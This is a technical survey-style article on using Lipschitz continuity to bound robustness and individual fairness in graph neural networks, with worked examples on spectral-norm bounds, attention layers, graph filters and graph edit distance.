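# Lipschitz continuity as a test of robustness and individual fairness in graph neural networks

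## What the Lipschitz condition asks of a graph network

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins a pair of nodes. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, while in a social network the nodes are members and the edges are friendships. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called features, such as an atom's charge or a person's age and income. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) lists drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation among the uses of these models.

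Robustness and individual fairness both require a graph neural network to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A network is robust if small changes to a graph, whether from noise or tampering, don't change the output much. It is individually fair if it treats people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Lipschitz continuity expresses both requirements mathematically by limiting the distance between two outputs to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. This is difficult to apply to graphs mainly because they, unlike vectors, have no standard distance.

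### Message passing

The best-known family of graph neural networks is the message-passing network. It holds one vector for every node, which at the start is just the node's features, and it updates all the vectors in rounds called layers. In each layer, an aggregation step combines the vectors of a node's neighbours into a single vector m(v), and an update step mixes m(v) with the node's own vector h(v). Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, use the update

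h_new(v) = σ(W₁·h(v) + W₂·m(v) + b)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b. The function σ, called ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its neighbours. After two layers, it also depends on their neighbours, and so on.

Three kinds of aggregation matter here. A plain sum adds up the neighbours' vectors. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025) build their analysis on it in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*. A mean divides the plain sum by the number of neighbours, and a normalised sum divides the plain sum by the number of nodes in the whole graph. For a node with 1,000 neighbours, all with feature 1, in a graph of 10,000 nodes, the plain sum is 1,000, the mean is 1 and the normalised sum is 0.1.

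Some tasks, such as flagging accounts that look fraudulent in a payment network, need an output for every node, and the final node vectors are that output. Other tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, need one output for the whole graph, so a readout step adds or averages all the node vectors into one. Neither aggregation nor readout depends on the order of the nodes, so two isomorphic graphs (the same graph with its nodes renumbered) always get the same output.

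Some pairs of different graphs also get the same output, whatever the weights. The Weisfeiler–Leman test can identify these pairs. It gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly replaces that colour with a new one that encodes the node's old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the number of nodes of each colour ends up different in two graphs, the graphs are different. If the counts agree, the test is inconclusive, and no message-passing network can separate the pair. Nerem and colleagues use the standard example of two separate triangles and a ring of six nodes, all with equal features. Every node in either graph has two neighbours of its own colour, so all the nodes continue to share one colour. The graphs are still different, because only the ring contains a path through four different nodes.

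### Distances and constants

A metric is a distance with four properties. It is zero from any object to itself, it is the same in both directions, it is never greater than the total distance through a third object, and it is zero only between identical objects. A pseudometric has the first three properties but may assign distance zero to different objects. Pseudometrics are common for graphs partly because, as Wittig and colleagues point out, computing a true metric that treats graphs that differ only in node numbering as identical is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic.

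Write d for the distance between inputs and D for the distance between outputs. A function f is Lipschitz continuous on a set of allowed inputs if some finite number K satisfies

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K · d(x, y) for all allowed x and y.

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. Jia and Zhang (2023), in *Promoting Fairness in GNNs*, write it equivalently for vectors as the supremum of the ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of different inputs. A single pair with a large ratio can therefore determine the constant for the entire domain.

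Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, according to *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks under Lipschitz constraints. Practitioners instead use a Lipschitz bound, a computable number at least as large as the constant. A small bound proves that the network is insensitive, but a network with a large bound may also be insensitive, because its constant may be far below the bound.

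The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁, and f by at most K₂, then applying g and then f stretches them by at most K₁·K₂. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the constants for ordinary layers under the Euclidean distance. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. Three layers with constants 2, 3 and 1.5 give a bound of 9.

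That product often overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) compared the computed bound for a small image classifier with an estimate of the true constant, which they took from the steepest gradients they could find. The bound was about 40 times the estimate after ordinary training, and 1.4 times the estimate after training that pushed the bound down relative to the network's margins. The tightness of a bound therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the formula.

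Those figures concern a global constant, which is valid for all allowed inputs. A local constant is valid only near one input, where it is never larger than the global one and can give a stronger guarantee. In the ordinary network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the local estimate improved on the global one by a factor of only 1.13, and nearly all the looseness in their bound came from the multiplication.

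### From a constant to a robustness certificate

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the vector of scores is L-Lipschitz, with the Euclidean distance between score vectors, and suppose that at input x the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m. Now change x by a distance ε. The score vector moves by at most Lε. For a rival class to catch up, the top score must fall by some amount a and the rival must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least m. But a² + b² cannot exceed (Lε)², and under that limit the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, where it reaches √2·Lε. If √2·Lε is less than m, no rival can catch up. Hence no change smaller than

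m / (√2·L)

alters the prediction. With m = 1.4 and L = 10, this radius is 1.4/14.14, or about 0.099.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this for images, using a computed bound in place of L. Because the bound was loose for the ordinary network, the median certified radius was only 0.012, while the perturbations that changed the label in an attack had a median size of 0.97. Their training method raised the median certified radius to 1.02.

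The derivation also holds for graphs, because it doesn't depend on x being an image, but the radius is then measured in the graph distance used to define L. A radius of 0.099 is a modest guarantee if the distance is between feature vectors, but it guarantees nothing about edge deletions if each deleted edge counts as 1, because even a single deletion exceeds the radius.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction can be stable too. The Lipschitz condition applies to the scores rather than the predicted class, which changes abruptly at a decision boundary. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, observe that requiring any two sufficiently close inputs, anywhere in the domain, to get the same class would force the same output everywhere, because one can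 move from any input to any other in tiny steps, none of which may change the class. A workable global condition must therefore either limit how fast the scores change or make an exception near the boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, take the second approach and compare only pairs in which the network classifies at least one input with high confidence.

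### The fairness condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put individual fairness in the same form. Their classifier M assigns to each person x a probability distribution Mx over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan offer. They require, for every two people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how different their distributions are. This is the Lipschitz condition with K = 1; a different constant would only rescale d. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If one applicant has a 70% chance and the other has a 60% chance, their distributions are 0.1 apart, so the condition holds only if d(x, y) is at least 0.1.

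Because M is randomized, its outcomes for two people can differ by a fraction. If M had to answer yes or no with certainty, the difference would be either 0 or 1, and everyone within a distance of less than 1 from an accepted applicant would also have to be accepted. A chain of such small steps could then again force the same decision on very different people.

The condition depends on d, which Dwork and colleagues assume someone will supply. Formally, d need only be non-negative, symmetric and zero from a person to themselves, and the triangle inequality is optional. They want d to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They count justifying its availability among the most challenging aspects of their framework. In graph learning, researchers have disagreed about who should supply d since the early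 InFoRM framework.

They also remark that a fair classifier always exists, because giving everybody the same distribution satisfies the condition for any d. They therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the condition, which a linear program can find. Robustness has the same problem. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal if one demands an extremely large certified radius. A low Lipschitz constant is useful only alongside accuracy or a lower bound on output distances that excludes constant maps.

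### Two comparisons under one inequality

In a robustness claim, x and y are two versions of one graph, as recorded and after an error or an attack. In a fairness claim, they are two real individuals. The same inequality applies in both cases. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, treat both as cases of "input-output robustness", which requires that inputs within a distance ε of each other have outputs within δ. A K-Lipschitz function meets that requirement for every ε, with δ = Kε.

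Robustness and individual fairness differ mostly in the input distance. Athavale and colleagues call a network fair if it gives the same class to two inputs that have nearly equal non-sensitive features but different sensitive ones, such as gender or race. In effect, this distance leaves out the sensitive features. *fAux* (2022), a paper on testing for individual fairness, also finds the two criteria nearly identical in form, but argues that robustness tests for vulnerability to anomalous inputs, while individual fairness tests for sensitivity to protected attributes.

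The same model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition when it is read as a test of robustness and violate it when it is read as a test of fairness. Suppose a score equals half of s, where s is a protected attribute with value 0 or 1. With a distance that counts s like any other feature, the Lipschitz constant is 0.5, which seems acceptable. With a distance that omits s, two people who differ only in s are at distance zero but their scores differ by 0.5, so no constant satisfies the condition. A small Lipschitz constant under a robustness distance is evidence of fairness only if the fairness distance is at least as large as the robustness distance, up to a constant factor.

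The readings also differ in how much of the domain they need. A certificate for one prediction may need only a local Lipschitz constant, but global individual fairness is a claim about all pairs of individuals. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a paper on certified fair training, explains that global individual fairness implies local individual fairness but not the reverse, and that it is harder to verify because verification must cover the entire input space. For graphs, *SaGIF* (2025) reports that earlier work on individual fairness uses the Lipschitz condition as its mathematical foundation, with separate distances for inputs and outputs.

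### Three choices, and a small example

The claim that a graph network is Lipschitz is incomplete without an input distance, an output distance and a domain of allowed inputs. The domain is easier to overlook than the two distances, but it can determine whether a single constant works. In a complete graph, every node is a neighbour of every other. If a layer adds the features of all neighbours to those of the node itself, raising each feature by 0.01 raises each node's total by 0.01 times the number of nodes, so a constant that works for graphs of 100 nodes fails for graphs of 1,000. Nerem and colleagues show that one constant holds across all graph sizes if the number of neighbours is capped. They need no cap if the layers use means or normalised sums and the readout takes an average.

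Allowing graphs of any size also makes the input distance harder to choose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another, always places graphs with different numbers of nodes far apart. But *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (2023) points out that most message-passing networks hardly react to one extra node in a large graph.

Two small graphs illustrate the dependence on distance. Graph one is a single edge joining two nodes, and graph two is a path of three nodes. Every feature is 1. The network has one layer, which adds the features of each node's neighbours to the node's own, and a readout that sums over the nodes. It has no other weights.

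- On the edge, each node gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the readout gives 2 + 2 = 4.
- On the path, each end node gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the middle node gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the readout gives 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

The two outputs differ by 3. If the input distance between the two graphs is 1, the Lipschitz constant is at least 3, and if the distance is 0.5, the constant is at least 6. The bound also depends on the architecture. With a mean over neighbours and an averaging readout, both graphs would have an output of 2, so this pair would not constrain the constant.

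If the input distance compares only the average feature of each graph, it is zero here because both averages are 1, and the inequality becomes 3 ≤ K·0. No finite K satisfies this, so one such pair rules out a Lipschitz constant for the whole domain. The two triangles and the six-node ring have equal outputs, so the inequality holds for them with any K, whatever the input distance between them. The input distance must therefore be nonzero for every pair of inputs to which the network gives different outputs, and it may also be nonzero for pairs with equal outputs.

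The interpretation of such a failure depends on the purpose of the test. In a fairness claim, a distance of zero means that two individuals have been judged alike for the task, so different outputs are a violation by the network. In a robustness claim, the fault is more likely to lie in the distance measure, which ignores a change that matters. The condition can also fail when no distance is exactly zero. If a domain contains infinitely many pairs whose input distances shrink towards zero while their outputs stay 3 apart, the ratio of output distance to input distance grows without limit, and no Lipschitz constant exists.

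## Changes to node features on a fixed graph

In the simplest case, the graph stays fixed and only the node features change, which avoids the difficulties of comparing different graphs. The features form a matrix X with one row per node and one column per feature. The distance between two such matrices is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries.

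### The product bound

Consider a network whose layers have the form

X_new = ReLU(A·X·W)

Here W is a learned weight matrix, and A is a matrix that describes the graph. If A is the raw adjacency matrix, each entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by A computes the plain sum over each node's neighbours.

Now compare the outputs for two feature matrices X and Y. ReLU has constant 1, so the outputs are no further apart than AXW and AYW, whose difference is A(X − Y)W. Multiplying by A on the left lengthens each column of X − Y by at most ‖A‖, the spectral norm (largest singular value) of A. Multiplying by W on the right lengthens each row by at most ‖W‖. One layer therefore has a constant of at most ‖A‖·‖W‖, and a network of L layers has a constant of at most

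‖A‖^L · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ··· ‖W_L‖.

Some layers also apply a second weight matrix V to the node's own vector. The constants of the two terms add, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves in general, so the layer's bound becomes ‖V‖ + ‖A‖·‖W‖.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of A. Consider a three-layer network with weight norm 3 in each layer, applied to a star graph in which one hub joins 100 leaves. The raw adjacency matrix has norm √100 = 10, so the bound is (10·3)³ = 27,000. Graph convolutional networks instead divide each edge's entry by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). Every nonzero entry then becomes 0.1, which reduces the matrix's norm to 1 and the bound to 27.

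The gap appears in the network's actual outputs, not just in the bound. Suppose each node has one non-negative feature and each W is the number 3. If the hub's feature rises by 0.1 and each leaf's by 0.01, one layer with the raw matrix raises the hub by 3·100·0.01 = 3 and each leaf by 3·0.1 = 0.3, which is 30 times the original change. After three layers the factor is exactly 27,000.

Averaging over neighbours doesn't reduce the largest possible change here, at least in Euclidean distance. If the hub's feature rises by 1, the average at each of the 100 leaves also rises by 1, because the hub is each leaf's only neighbour. The total change is √100 = 10, which equals the maximum for the unnormalised adjacency matrix.

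As a robustness guarantee, the bound covers noise or tampering in the recorded features of any number of nodes at once. It is less informative about fairness. It limits how much an applicant's score can change if the recorded income of the applicant or a friend changes. But it doesn't limit the difference between the scores of two applicants who have the same features but different neighbours, and it treats a protected attribute like any other feature.

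### Why an unbounded domain is no obstacle, and when it becomes one

A finite Lipschitz constant exists even though the features can be any real numbers, because matrix multiplication turns X − Y into A(X − Y)W however large the entries of X are, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. No single constant works for the function x², because the same change in x has a larger effect when x is large. Increasing x by 0.1 raises x² by 0.21 when x starts at 1, and by about 200 when x starts at 1,000.

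Attention layers resemble x² in this respect because they multiply features by weights that depend on the features. An attention layer computes a score for each neighbour from its features, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (each proportional to e raised to the score), and takes the weighted average of the neighbours' vectors.

Suppose a node has two neighbours with features (0, 1,000) and (0, −1,000), and each neighbour's score is its first feature. The two weights are equal, so the weighted average is (0, 0). Raising the first neighbour's first feature by 0.01 increases its weight from 0.5 to about 0.5025 and moves the second entry of the average to about 5, so the output moves about 500 times as far as the input. With a million in place of 1,000, the factor would be about 500,000. Larger features increase it without limit, so no global Lipschitz constant exists.

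*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) bounds the layer's derivative by the sum of two terms. The first is the norm of the matrix of attention weights, which is at most √m for m output vectors. The second is √2·R·G, where R is the length of the longest input vector and G is the norm of the scores' derivative. This second term grows without limit as R grows. If the domain limits the length of feature vectors and G is also bounded, as it is for linear scores, then the sum is bounded and the layer is Lipschitz on that domain. In the example, the bound is about 1 + 1,414 = 1,415, compared with the observed factor of 500.

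Their remedy, LipschitzNorm, needs no limit on the features. For linear scores, it divides every score by R and by the norm of the score's own parameters. In the example, the score changes by 0.00001 instead of 0.01. Both entries of the average move by about 0.005, so the output moves by about 0.007, however large the features are. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most e·√(m/n) + √8 for m outputs and n input vectors, or about 3.7 for one output and ten neighbours. LipschitzNorm also makes attention less selective. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so no neighbour can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another.

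Dasoulas and colleagues wanted to stop gradients from exploding in deep networks, and they report substantial gains for graph attention networks with 10 to 30 layers. Later work has not produced strong robustness certificates from Lipschitz attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the attention-based architecture behind language models) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training. Luo and colleagues collect bounds from 2024 and 2025 for the transformer's form of attention, all of which still grow with the size of the input.

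### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Even without attention, the product bound can be well above the true constant, which is NP-hard to compute. A simple network built on any connected graph shows why both are true. Each edge is given a direction, and the network takes one number per edge as input. Each node adds the numbers on its incoming edges, subtracts those on its outgoing edges and applies ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the results over all nodes.

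Each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern the network is linear. Its slope with respect to an edge's number is 1 or −1 if the edge joins an on node to an off node, and 0 otherwise, so the overall slope is the square root of the number of edges between the two groups. Every split of the nodes into two non-empty groups occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest number of edges that any split can cut. Finding that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

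For a triangle, the best split separates one node from the other two and cuts two edges, so the constant is √2, or about 1.41. The product bound is √3·√3 = 3. It is too large because the final sum responds most strongly when all three nodes' values rise together, which can't happen. What enters one node leaves another, so the three values before ReLU always sum to zero.

An ordinary network is a graph network on a single node with A = 1, so computing the Lipschitz constant is at least as hard for graph networks. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that even approximating the constant is intractable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption in complexity theory.

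### Tighter estimates, and networks with a known constant

Luo and colleagues compare several ways to improve on the product, in which tighter bounds and stronger guarantees require more computation. SeqLip measures how closely the direction that one layer amplifies most aligns with the direction that the next layer amplifies most. If these directions were random and independent in very wide layers, each pair of consecutive layers would reduce the bound by a factor of π, and a bound of 27 for three layers would fall to about 2.7. The directions in trained networks aren't independent, so the actual reduction is uncertain.

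LipSDP uses only the fact that each activation's slope lies in a known range, such as 0 to 1, and solves a convex optimisation problem for an upper bound that holds for all activations of that kind. LipMIP treats the on and off states as integer variables and finds the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded domain, with distance measured by the sum of absolute differences or by the largest difference. Both need much more computation than the product. CLEVER needs little computation because it samples gradients near one input and extrapolates to their maximum, but it gives no guarantee. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for graphs, since each layer has 160,000 ReLUs when there are 10,000 nodes with 16 features each.

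The alternative is to build the network so that its constant is known from the start. The simplest method that Brau and colleagues describe divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Other methods keep the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths, either by computing them from free parameters or by restricting each training step to orthogonal matrices. A penalty on departures from orthogonality is easier to add but makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. If the graph matrix A has norm 1, any method that keeps the weight norms at or below 1 gives the network ReLU(AXW) a global constant of at most 1.

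Brau and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a 1-Lipschitz network with margin certificates for one image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24. They also warn about numerical errors. The usual iterative method for computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius. In one demonstration they cite, a flawed certifier declared 98.42% of handwritten test digits robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

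### Constraining a filter's frequency response

The norm of a weight matrix ignores the graph. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, use a constraint that takes the graph into account. Their layers consist of graph filters, which combine information from several distances at once:

h₁x + h₂Sx + h₃S²x + ...

The vector x holds one number per node, S is a symmetric matrix describing the graph, and training sets the K coefficients h₁ to h_K. Multiplying by S moves information one step along the edges, so S²x collects information from two steps away.

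If x is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the filter multiplies it by

H(λ) = h₁ + h₂λ + h₃λ² + ...

This polynomial is the filter's frequency response. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can be chosen perpendicular to one another, so the filter stretches no combination of them more than the single eigenvector it stretches most. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly the largest |H(λ)| over the eigenvalues of S. For example, the star's normalised matrix has eigenvalues −1, 0 and 1. The filter H(λ) = 1 − λ² has responses 0, 1 and 0, so its constant is 1, while adding the norms of its two terms would give 2.

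Arghal and colleagues train the network under the constraint |H(λ)| ≤ c for every filter, and correct the coefficients after each training step. They state their guarantee for a family of distances, but their proof assumes that the eigenvector matrix preserves length, which is true in general only for the Euclidean distance. The correction step drops a similar matrix, so |H(λ)| can exceed c by a factor of up to √K. A layer with F input and G output features contains F·G filters, whose joint Lipschitz constant can reach c·√(FG) even if each filter satisfies the constraint.

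The approach extends well to many graphs. A filter's constant depends on a graph only through its eigenvalues, so a limit on |H(λ)| over an interval covers every graph whose eigenvalues lie in that interval, even if there are infinitely many such graphs. Checking a whole interval means checking infinitely many points, so Arghal and colleagues enforce the limit on m randomly drawn eigenvalues. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ the limit then holds on a share of at least 1 − ε of the eigenvalues, provided that

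m ≥ (4/ε)·(K·ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

With four coefficients, 978 samples are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the limit holds for 90% of the eigenvalues. This guarantee is weaker than a Lipschitz bound for all the graphs, because a single eigenvalue in the remaining 10% can break the bound for its graph. In practice, a low-degree polynomial can't rise far between closely spaced samples, and in the experiment the limit held over the whole interval.

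That experiment used 1,000 samples from the interval −0.75 to 1.25 to train a controller for a flock of moving agents, whose communication graph changes at every step. The constrained network stayed stable under random noise and did nearly as well under attack as a network trained against that attack. In a second task, finding the source of a signal spreading over a fixed graph, it also kept its performance as noise increased and lost very little on clean data. Arghal and colleagues trained it without information about the type of noise in either task.

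### When the graph matrix itself changes

The frequency response also determines how a filter reacts to changes in S. In *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019) hold the features fixed and compare the filters that the same coefficients produce on two graphs with the same number of nodes. They define the distance between two graph matrices as the largest difference in output over all inputs of length 1, after renumbering the nodes to make that difference as small as possible.

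They treat absolute changes and changes relative to the existing edge weights separately. For absolute changes, a filter is stable if H is Lipschitz as a function of λ. For relative changes, it must be integral Lipschitz, which in essence requires

|λ·H′(λ)| ≤ C

for some constant C, where H′ is the slope of H. The simplest relative change shows why. If every edge weight grows by 1%, an eigenvalue of 10 moves by 0.1 while an eigenvalue of 0.1 moves by only 0.001. The response at λ changes by roughly 0.01·λ·H′(λ), which the condition limits to 0.01·C. The plain neighbour sum has H(λ) = λ, so on the star with 100 leaves C must be at least 10.

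*Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives an explicit bound for a relative change of size ε:

ε·(1 + δ√n)·C·G + terms of order ε²

Here n is the number of nodes, G is the number of output features, and δ measures how far the eigenvectors of the change are misaligned with those of the graph. If δ isn't small, the guarantee weakens as the graph grows. If all edge weights grow uniformly, δ can be set to zero, and the guarantee no longer depends on the size of the graph.

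The condition requires a filter to be nearly flat at large eigenvalues, so the filter can't tell apart two signals that belong to neighbouring large eigenvalues. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) also notes that separating the two largest eigenvalues takes a sharp transition, which violates the condition. Gama and colleagues argue that a neural network, unlike a single linear filter, can avoid this trade-off between stability and the ability to separate signals. The network's nonlinear step moves part of the signal from large eigenvalues to small ones, where the next layer's filters can separate signals and remain stable. They prove that a network of such filters is also stable.

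This result is weaker than a global Lipschitz constant in two ways. It omits terms of order ε², so it is informative only for small changes, and its bound is proportional to the length of the features. If S changes by E, then Sx changes by Ex, which doubles when the features double. When both the graph and the features can vary, a Lipschitz constant therefore requires bounded features, as it does with attention. Gama and colleagues are concerned with errors in estimating the graph and gradual changes over time, not deliberate attacks.

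*Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) later proved a version of the theorem for random changes to the graph, under a generalised form of the condition and with a constant proportional to the number of nodes. Arghal and colleagues turned the condition into a training constraint. λ·H′(λ) is also a polynomial in λ, so their sampling method applies to it unchanged.

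### Bounding expected change

All these bounds protect against the worst perturbation, which may be rare. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, ask instead how likely a perturbation within a budget ε is to move the output by more than a threshold σ. They call a network robust at level γ if this probability is at most γ. For attacks on node features in a graph convolutional network, they prove that one can take

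γ = (product of the weight norms)·w·ε/σ

The number w is the largest weighted count of walks from any node in the graph, where each walk is weighted by the normalised edge entries along it. Abbahaddou and colleagues infer that feature attacks tend to have less effect on sparse graphs, where a change can spread along fewer walks.

The formula gives less information about the average case than the definition suggests. On a ring, every node has two neighbours and w = 1. With three layers of weight norm 3, a budget of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, γ is 27·0.01/0.5 = 0.54. But the layer-by-layer argument shows that perturbations within this budget can move an output by at most 27·0.01 = 0.27, so the true probability of exceeding the threshold is zero. Doubling the budget raises γ above 1, where it no longer constrains the probability. Abbahaddou and colleagues measure average behaviour with a separate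 method that estimates the probability by sampling perturbations.

They also bound the effect of changes to the graph. This bound multiplies ε/σ by P·‖X‖·(1 + L·P), where P is the product of the L weight norms. For three layers of norm 1 this factor is 4·‖X‖, and for three layers of norm 3 it is 2,214·‖X‖. Large weights therefore increase the bound much more when an attacker can alter edges, and the bound again depends on the size of the features.

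Abbahaddou and colleagues' defence, GCORN, keeps the weight matrices of a graph convolutional network close to orthonormal during training, which holds their spectral norms near 1. The feature bound uses other matrix norms, based on sums of the entries' absolute values, which can still reach 4 for a 16 × 16 orthogonal matrix. The researchers report that GCORN outperformed existing defences against feature attacks on standard node and graph classification datasets.

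*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) presents GCORN alongside RobustCRF, a follow-up method that works with any trained graph network without retraining it or changing its weights. RobustCRF adjusts the predictions when the network is in use, assuming that inputs with similar structure near a given graph should get similar predictions.

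## Edit distance, which counts changed nodes and edges

Edit distance is the smallest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into another. These changes can add or remove nodes and edges, so edit distance can be used to compare a single edge with a path of three nodes, which isn't possible with bounds for a fixed set of nodes.

### Definition and costs

Limmer and Kriege (2026), in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*, define an edit as the insertion, deletion or relabelling of a node or an edge. A cost function c assigns each edit a non-negative cost. The edit distance between graphs G and H is the minimum of

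c(e₁) + c(e₂) + ... + c(e_k)

over all sequences of edits e₁, ..., e_k that turn G into a graph isomorphic to H. A sequence must delete a node's edges before it deletes the node.

One can also define the distance as the lowest total cost of mismatches over all ways of matching the nodes of G with those of H. Bülte, Mayer and Müller (2026) point out in *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* that both definitions give the same distance if the costs of the individual edits form a metric.

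Under unit costs, every edit counts as 1. Turning the edge into the three-node path takes two edits, one to add a node with feature 1 and one to connect it. No shorter sequence works, because the path has one more node and one more edge than the original graph. The one-layer sum network had outputs of 4 and 7 for these graphs. The outputs differ by 3 and the edit distance is 2, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 3/2 = 1.5.

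Other costs give other distances. Three of the cost functions that Limmer and Kriege discuss have these values for the small graphs used so far:

| Costs | Add or delete a node | Add or delete an edge | Edge to three-node path | Two triangles to six-node ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Edges only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Nodes only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 4 comes from deleting one edge from each triangle and adding two edges to close the ring. Edit distance is finer than necessary here, since message-passing networks can't distinguish these two graphs.

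Edit distance is easiest to compute when it counts only changed nodes, because an algorithm can then find the best matching in cubic time. But this version puts any two graphs with the same nodes at distance zero, even if their edges differ. Adding an edge changes the output of a sum network, so the network has no Lipschitz constant under this distance.

Limmer and Kriege's labels are categories, such as the type of an atom. For numerical features, an edit can count in proportion to the size of the change, so that a small change in income adds little to the distance.

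### Why it is hard to compute

Edit distance under unit costs, like any true metric on graphs, is at least as hard to compute as testing for isomorphism, and it is NP-hard. Limmer and Kriege describe the standard proof, which uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph H contains a graph G. If it does, the shortest sequence of edits from G to H only adds the missing nodes and edges, so the distance equals the difference in the number of nodes plus the difference in the number of edges. If it doesn't, the distance is larger. A fast algorithm for edit distance would therefore also solve the containment problem quickly.

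Limmer and Kriege prove that computing edit distance remains NP-hard even for two paths, if the edges have labels and only edge edits count toward the distance.

Edit distance is also hard to approximate. Bülte and colleagues cite a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any finite factor of the true distance, unless graph isomorphism is solvable in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would have to return zero for isomorphic graphs and a positive number for all others, so it would also solve graph isomorphism. If the edit costs needn't form a metric, *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019) rules out such an algorithm under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP.

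According to Bülte and colleagues, the best exact tree searches handle benchmark graphs of around 50 nodes, and integer programming handles up to 100. Their algorithm works when a few nodes are enough to split one of the graphs into balanced parts, as in planar graphs. It takes roughly 4ⁿ steps for n nodes, while trying every matching takes n!. For 20 nodes, that is about a trillion steps instead of two million trillion. For larger graphs, practitioners estimate the distance by solving simpler matching problems or, more recently, by using trained networks.

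Some uses of the Lipschitz condition do not require the exact edit distance. The cost of any sequence of edits that turns one graph into the other is an upper limit on the distance, even if some of the edits are unnecessary. If a network is known to be K-Lipschitz, its outputs for the two graphs differ by at most K times that cost. If a network is not known to be K-Lipschitz and its outputs differ by more than that, the pair violates the condition, because the true distance cannot exceed the cost. Showing that a particular pair satisfies the condition does require the exact distance or a lower limit on it.

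### One edit with an unlimited effect

The more serious problem is that a simple network may have no Lipschitz constant. One example is a two-layer version of the sum network from the edge-and-path example. Its input is two separate stars, each with a hub and n leaves, and every node has the feature 1.

After the first layer, each node holds its degree plus 1. In the second layer, each node passes its value to every neighbour and keeps a copy, so its value appears degree + 1 times in the final sum. The output is therefore the sum of (degree + 1)² over all nodes.

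Joining the two hubs with an edge costs one edit. It raises the degree of each hub from n to n + 1, so each hub's share of the output grows by

(n + 2)² − (n + 1)² = 2n + 3.

The output changes by 4n + 6 in total, which is 46 for n = 10 and 4,006 for n = 1,000. A Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 4n + 6 for every n, so no finite constant exists.

This failure comes from combining depth with high degree, not from large weights or features, since all features are 1 and the weights never vary. With only one layer, the output is the sum of degree + 1 over all nodes, so the new edge changes it by 2, whatever n is. In the second layer, each hub sends its altered value to all its leaves. With three layers, the change is 2n² + 20n + 14, or about two million for n = 1,000.

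Edit distance gives an edge between two hubs the same weight as an edge between two isolated nodes, although the first affects far more of the network. A distance can avoid this problem by giving more weight to changes that affect more of the network, as tree-based distances do.

### Limits that restore a constant

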